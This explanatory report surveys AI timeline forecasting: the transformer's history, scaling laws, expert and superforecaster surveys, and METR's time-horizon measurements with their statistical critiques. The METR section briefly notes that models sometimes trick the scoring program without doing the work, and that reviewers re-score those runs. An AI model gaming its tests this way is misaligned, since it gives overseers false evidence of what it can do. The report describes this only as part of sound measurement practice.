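# When the Next AI Breakthrough on the Scale of the Transformer Might Come, and Whether a Jump in Capability After 2040 Is Plausible

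## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability it does not yet have. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish such estimates, usually called "AI timelines", with dates ranging from the next year or two into the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions.

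Discussions of AI timelines often confuse three questions. The first is when AI will be able to complete a complex project on its own, working for weeks or months from a loose brief to a finished result. The second is when someone will find a new method on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design on which today's large language models are based. (A large language model is a network that learns to predict text and then usually gets further training to follow instructions and solve tasks.) The third is whether AI's abilities could still rise sharply after 2040, meaning much faster than the preceding trend and within a few years.

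These events need not happen together. Current methods might enable AI to do project work unaided, without another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. A new method might appear in 2028 but make little difference outside the laboratories until 2033. A jump in capability after 2040 could be what first lets AI manage projects, or AI might manage them by 2030 and jump again after 2040 from a much higher level. Many published forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than any of these events directly. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, but each forecaster defines it differently.

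### From the transformer to reasoning models

Before 2017 the leading language systems were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. The summary at word 50 depends on the summary at word 49, so a computer cannot start on word 50 until it has finished word 49, however many processors it has. Any information from the first word that matters to the fiftieth must also survive 49 updates.

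Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. Their design, the transformer, relates words to each other directly, through an operation called attention. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of the other words, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values using those weights. With all the queries stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, and with d_k for the length of a key, the formula is

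Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Softmax turns the scores into weights, and dividing by √d_k stops the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. During training, a chip can process a whole passage at once because no step has to wait for the previous word. Attention also connects the first word to the fiftieth as directly as to the second. The drawback is that the amount of calculation grows with the square of the passage's length.

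Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, and the transformer was new in dropping the recurrence. The team worked mainly on translation, and the results did not look like the start of an era. Translating from English to German, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was about two points above the previous best. Training took 3.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and a smaller version took 12 hours. In hindsight the speed mattered more than the two points, because it let researchers train the same design on far more text.

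Most of what followed was making the models larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 17 billion within about two years. The paper introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several.

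A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had given laboratories a reason to pay for such growth. They measured the amount of calculation used to train a model, called its compute, and found that the model's error in predicting text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%. That is a small gain, but the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a company could estimate the gain from a larger model before spending the money.

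A model that predicts web text more accurately is not necessarily more useful, and GPT-3 often did not do what its users wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model, and the team trained a second network to predict their rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored higher. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

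OpenAI made ChatGPT by applying the same procedure to conversations, starting from a model that had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). It released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025).

The next large change came in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, describes the method. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, has it write out its reasoning, and adjusts it to favour reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a chain of 20 steps about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82%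 of the time. On GPQA, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023, while o1 scored 70%. Companies then connected such models to a memory and to software tools to make agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps.

Five years and five months separate the transformer from the product that made most people notice it. "When will the next breakthrough come?" can mean either when it will be invented or when most people will notice its effect. If a forecaster gives the first date and a reader takes it for the second, the forecast will look five years too early. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, attributes most of the gap to scaling up, which leaves open whether a future method would need as long.

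The definition of a breakthrough is similarly loose. Alexander's list of landmarks since 2017 has the transformer, human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. Somebody who counts all of these will expect the next one much sooner than somebody who counts only the transformer. If a breakthrough has to be a method on which a whole generation of AI systems is then built, the transformer clearly qualifies. Human feedback and reasoning are harder to classify, because nearly every leading model now uses both, but both are ways of training a transformer.

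By late 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics and found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Teams of agents had broken into a real company's systems. AI is much weaker at work that has no clear test of success or depends on a great deal of context, and at projects that last months and involve many people. Current models also cannot keep learning on the job as a new employee does, because their parameters stay fixed once training ends. Success is uneven even on well-defined technical work. The best models complete tasks that take humans more than 16 hours about half the time, but they succeed four times in five only on tasks of about three hours. Whether AI can complete projects unaided is therefore still an open question, though AI is much more capable than it was when most of the published forecasts appeared.

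### Medians, quartiles and "if it happens at all"

To express uncertainty about when an event will happen, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of years. The usual summary is the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The quartiles are the years by which the forecaster gives it a 25% and a 75% chance. A median of 2035 leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later or never, so it is not a prediction that the event will happen in 2035.

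A forecast should give the chance that an event ever happens separately from when it would happen if it does. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

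It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But 2050 is the median only within the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives before 2100. The chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Treated the same way, the lower quartile becomes a 20% chance by 2039 and the upper quartile a 60% chance by 2065. The year at which the overall chance reaches 50% falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (The sums are rough, because they multiply one panel median by another.)

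For the years after 2040, the conversion is more informative than the headline. It gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, about a 60% chance of arriving in the six decades after that, and a 20% chance of not arriving before 2100. These probabilities describe when AGI might arrive, not how quickly capability would be rising at that point.

The spread is also lopsided, with a long right tail, because when the median is near, an event can come at most a few years before it but many decades after. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked 2,778 of them in October 2023 when machines would be able to do various things, and averaged their probabilities for each year. For AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110.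 The 20% point is 16 years before the median, and the 80% point is 63 years after it.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) objects to quoting the median alone for this reason, and recommends giving two points on the curve. He also warns against reading a combined curve as a shared opinion, since it may not match any respondent's view. After he merged two versions of the survey's question, the middle half of respondents put the chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

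### How wording moves a date

The two versions that Adamczewski merged differ only in that one is about tasks and the other about occupations. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of their respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 when the same would be true of every occupation. Both groups were to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

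This gap is hard to explain. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Yet the gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Perhaps people who think about occupations picture physical work or, despite the instruction, employers actually replacing staff. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

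Another calculation favours the earlier date, though not decisively, because it relies on the same researchers' judgement. The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, takes each researcher's estimate of how far their own field has come towards human level and projects that progress forward. The median projection reaches human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years when researchers were asked directly about tasks and 93 when they were asked about occupations.

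Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer requested, even when the definition stays the same. Half the survey's respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and their combined median for "every task" was 17 years away, or 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their combined median was 34 years away, or 2057.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-standing question on AGI whose definition requires general robotic ability but not the ability to carry out long projects or produce original scientific insights. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, calls this definition both too strict and too loose, because an AI that could do most office jobs might fail it for lack of a good robot body, while an AI that couldn't do most remote work might meet it. For the question about complex projects, the missing requirements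 matter more than the robotic one.

Finally, it matters when a forecast was made. In 2023, the surveyed researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, around 2050. AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. One early solution does not refute a forecast that gave some chance to early dates, but it is a good reason to check when a median was set before comparing it with a newer one.

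## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, after asking nearly the same questions in 2016 and 2022. Comparing the three surveys shows how far opinion has moved and suggests why. The table uses figures from Grace and colleagues to show the years by which the combined forecast gives a 10% or 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

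| Survey round | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers invented the transformer and trained GPT-3, and the median date for tasks moved by one year. In the next fourteen months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved by thirteen years, and the median for occupations moved by 48. The respondents publish at the field's main conferences, so they knew about the transformer long before ChatGPT. Apparently they changed their minds only after seeing a product that worked. If researchers revise their dates this way, surveys will reflect the next breakthrough only some years after its invention, once a company has scaled it up.

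Part of the movement may be noise, since 259 people answered the task question in 2016 and 461 in 2022, compared with 1,714 in 2023. Forecasts for narrower questions also moved much less than the headline forecast. The last two rounds both included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The expected date for these came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved back, while the date for "everything" came forward by more than a decade. The 10% date for the task question was later in 2023 than in 2016.

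AI Impacts tried hard to get a representative sample. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and offered $50. Fifteen per cent answered. The team compared 369 people who had answered with 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to answer as the average person invited, which matters because they see new models before release. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also somewhat less likely to answer, and their median date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 set of answers to the survey's critics, Grace concluded that correcting for their lower response rate would make the dates slightly earlier.

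The same post mentions another round that AI Impacts ran in 2024, with results still "coming soon". The survey's latest published forecasts are therefore from October 2023, before the first reasoning models.

Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after machines could do every task better than people, which bears on whether a sharp rise in capability could come late. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The median chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These answers have changed little since 2016. Together with a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, they suggest that respondents expect AI to keep improving for decades after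 it overtakes people, rather than to leap ahead within two years. The questions didn't cover a jump before that point, for instance from the level of a good assistant to that of a good manager.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts sends a survey to thousands of researchers every year or so, while the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the same few hundred people every month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a plan to continue for three years. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, who forecast much less progress than the heads of AI companies have.

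The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025: 97 people at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people in industry. Perhaps fewer than half of them work on AI itself. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events of all kinds.

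In the panel's eighth wave, in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. The experts' forecasts work out to roughly a 20% chance before 2040, 60% between 2040 and 2100, and 20% that AGI won't arrive this century. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100. The median year, if AGI does arrive, was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

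These shares are approximate, because the panelist with the median answer on whether AGI will ever arrive may not have the median answer on when. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 30% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The second gives 80% and 2%, and the third gives 100% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2039 are 7.5%, 1.6% and 90%, and the median of those is 7.5%. Real panels are larger and less extreme, and people who are confident that AGI will arrive probably also tend to expect it sooner, which makes multiplying the medians safer. Still, an estimate of 20% could easily be off by several points.

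The 20% for "not this century" also needs care, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. The panel could dispute AGI's existence, or take years to be convinced, after it had appeared. Forecasters who expect long arguments over whether a system qualifies should therefore give a later date than the one on which they expect the system to appear. The institute's footnote also words the definition differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

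The AI Impacts survey gives much higher odds of early arrival than the panel does. Its combined forecast for "every task" reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, passing roughly 35% in 2039, when the panel's forecast is 20%. This is surprising because AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, while the panel considered only desk work. Several differences probably contribute. AI Impacts asked what would be feasible, while the panel's question required a system to be on sale. AI Impacts also averaged the respondents' whole curves, so a minority with very early dates raises the forecast for the early years, whereas a median is not affected by how extreme that minority is. Adamczewski points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. The panel's definition also goes occupation by occupation, and in the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead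 of tasks made the median almost seventy years later.

### Eight-hour tasks and the world of 2040

In Wave 8, the institute also asked when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, a question likely to be answered much sooner. The measure comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring each task by how long a human expert needs for it. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute also asked how long the longest tasks completed at the 80% rate would be by the end of 2026. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

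The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a model would reach eight hours, about one and a quarter doublings later, in the autumn of 2027, which is close to the superforecasters' answer of 2028. The experts' answer of 2030 requires progress to slow drastically almost as soon as 2026 ends. Some of them may expect this, perhaps because they think money or chips will run short. More likely, many answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

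The short-range forecast nearly came true while the survey was still open. On 8 May, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Eight hours is only one working day, and the tasks are all software tasks, so even a correct forecast would be weak evidence of when AI can run a project that takes a team three months.

The institute also repeated a question about AI's wider effects from its first wave, in the summer of 2025. It uses a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by the end of 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The last two add up to about one chance in three that AI will have changed society at least as much as farming did. Among people who answered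 both times, the average rose slightly over the nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and of the rest, nearly as many went down as up.

The published highlights of the next two waves, from May to July 2026, contain no new AGI dates, but they do show what experts think would follow if AI arrived early. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under a slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the rapid scenario the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing at only 5% a year in 2050, and gives a one-in-ten chance of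 growth of 10% or more. These economies have grown at about 2% a year for the past two decades. So even when asked to assume that AI equals the best people by 2030, experts mostly expect its effects to be spread over decades. If they are right, people judging AI by its effects could mistake a rise in its abilities around 2030 for a jump in the 2040s.

Governments could keep the strongest AI systems off the market. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count as restricting a first release because the models were already public.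 Since the panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, a government that kept the strongest models off the market would push back the panel's date for AGI without slowing the technology.

### Whether current methods are enough

None of these surveys asked when somebody will invent a method as important as the transformer. The closest question was whether AI needs one. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. About three quarters of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They think more computing power will not supply some of the abilities AGI would need, such as learning on the job and retaining what it learns.

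That result includes no date, though people often quote it as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect a new method within five years. Combined with the AI Impacts survey, the result implies a rough limit on when researchers expect that method. If most researchers think AGI needs something new, and the median date for machines doing every task is 2047, then the typical researcher expects the new method some years before 2047, to leave time for development. The inference is loose because the two surveys had different respondents and definitions, but it suggests that most researchers who doubt scaling don't think AGI is far off.

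The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Someone who regards the training behind reasoning models as a new method could have predicted in 2025 that scaling would fail and still felt vindicated after AI improved enormously through 2026, while someone who regards it as more of the same would have to count that improvement against the sceptics.

Grace and colleagues also asked what had driven progress so far. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade if only half as much of some input had been available. They thought that all the inputs mattered, but that a slower fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, and less researcher effort or less improvement in algorithms the least. An implausible number of people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misread the question. Even so, researchers who attribute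 so much past progress to hardware have some reason to expect steady gains from more of it, whatever they think about AGI.

### How the forecasts have done

In the first wave of its survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, respondents expected 23% to choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its report and launch post after readers of the Effective Altruism Forum objected in November 2025 that it had not asked respondents for a probability.

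The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. A forecaster who expects either no votes for "rapid" or a bare majority would also answer 23% if they put the chance of that majority at nearly 46%. The answers are therefore compatible with any probability from 0% to about 46%, and they equal the probability only if the panel will be unanimous, whichever option it chooses. The AGI question in Wave 8 does not have this flaw, because forecasters were asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree.

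A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, offers a fairly clean test of AI forecasts. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how 421 people predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion for the end of 2025. They responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, when many commentators said that AI had hit a wall. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model. One of the organisers was the AI Futures Project, which is better known for predicting early dates for AI that automates AI research. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how prominent an issue AI would become with the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* adds that the questions tracked a scenario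 in which automated AI research sets off a surge in capability, so the survey probably attracted people who already took fast progress seriously.

Panels of experts have done worse at forecasting benchmark scores. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The result is less striking because the test had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Still, the institute had found in earlier work that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks,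 which covered competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects and the understanding of long texts.

In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed with the experts' medians, but individual experts differed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half ranged from 30% to 81%.

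On 20 November 2026, fourteen months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published, Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

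That plainly counts as substantial assistance. The AI Impacts question was stricter because it required a solution "without more input from humans", and its median forecast was 27 years from 2023, or 2050. Alpöge's guidance means the proof does not quite meet that condition, though 2050 now looks very late for the last step.

Some of the panelists who gave low probabilities were thinking about the rules of the prize, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. The only prize awarded so far took more than seven years. A proof published in November 2026 could not win before late 2028, so forecasters who took the question to be about the award were right to think 2027 almost impossible. Some of the low probabilities for 2027 are justified for this reason, but fewer of those for 2030 are.

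The forecasters' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Many of those with low forecasts argued that large language models could not do this kind of work at all, because it needed deep creativity and perhaps entirely new architectures. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Those with high forecasts mostly argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer, and that better language models, working with human mathematicians and tools such as Lean, would be enough. That is a fair description of what happened, so this kind of problem, at least, did not require a successor to the transformer.

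The proof alone would not discredit the panel, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the run of errors in the same direction, on programming, exams and now mathematics, makes 2050 look late as a median for AGI. How late is much harder to say, because all of these errors concern work with a checkable answer. The date of AGI on the panel's definition depends on the last occupations to be automated, including those in which nobody can easily check whether the work was good. Experts have a poor record of guessing which occupations those will be. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common answer was a job in computing or mathematics, where AI has since advanced furthest. It was named by 91 people, while only 49 named a job in management.

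## Controlled tests of how long a task AI can finish

The panel's forecast for eight-hour software tasks relies on METR's time horizon, the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. METR argued in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents often struggled more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. Exam questions are a poor test of this, so METR looked for a better measure.

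### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result.

METR first has about four people attempt each task and times them. They are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they get the same instructions and tools as the AI and are told to work as fast as they can. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that METR paid extra for speed or success, and that people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. The Berkeley statisticians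 Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR could not get usable timings for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those.

METR then runs each model six times on each of the same tasks, using software that gives the model tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program without doing the work, and re-score them.

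Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success, p, from the human time of a task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The parameter α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly a model's success rate declines as tasks get longer. At 50% success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the value of t for which log₂ t = α/β. At 80% success, the odds are four to one, so log₂ t = (α − ln 4)/β.

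The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is almost eleven times the second, or about 3.4 doublings, so β is ln 4 / 3.4, or roughly 0.4. This means each doubling of a task's length cut the model's odds of success by about a third.

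According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how hard a task is and not, as readers often assume, how long an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

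### From two seconds to sixteen hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 reached about 30 seconds. METR's first paper, covering models from 2019 to early 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

By the end of 2025 the best models could do almost everything in the suite, so in January 2026 METR revised it. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 of the 33 earlier models. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for five of them, with METR's 95% interval for the new estimate.

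| Model | Released | Old suite | Revised suite | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

After METR added tasks to its test, its estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the period since 2019, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Changing the tasks can thus shorten the doubling time by about a fifth with no change in the models, and starting the trend in a later year shortens it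 more.

Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, though Lee gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR put a preview of Claude Mythos at roughly 16 hours in May. METR also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. They are unreliable because METR sets the horizon at the task length where a model's success rate drops to half, and a model that completes nearly everything leaves only a few very long tasks to fix that point. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimates for the others.

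Choices in the analysis also affect the estimated time horizons. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered the 50% horizons by 10–15%. According to the same paper, the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher than METR had reported, though the correction could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

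The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra follows these numbers carefully and still underestimated them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, she described her forecast from a month earlier. Her median for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached half her median with ten months of the year left.

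### What a minute of human time is worth

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether every doubling of the horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks.

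Their fuller model adapts a statistical method used for school exams, which estimates both each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AI systems take the place of the pupils, and the tasks take the place of the questions. A task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes a human, partly on the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and partly on chance. The model also accounts for repeated runs tending to have similar outcomes. To test it, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it on four fifths of the task families and predicted success on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been held out once. It beat the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures of accuracy, and so did a simpler version with only the flexible curve.

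The curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Correcting for this changes the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and moves some of them outside METR's own intervals.

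The overall trend still holds. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the points fell almost exactly on METR's chart. METR's line therefore seems to track a real, steadily growing ability on these tasks, even if the label in minutes is wrong over part of the range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion in late November by allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%, because people who fail would mostly have needed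 longer. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the doubling time.

A smooth line on this chart does not prove that AI progress in general is smooth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Whether AI is improving exponentially or has just made a leap therefore depends partly on the units. For example, if tasks between a week and a month long were all about equally hard for an AI, a modest improvement would carry the horizon from a week to a month within a few months, and observers would see a jump in capability where there had been only ordinary progress. If difficulty rose steeply over the same range, the horizon would stall while the models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will continue the pattern of the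 current ones, the longest of which take people about 30 hours.

### The November 2026 update

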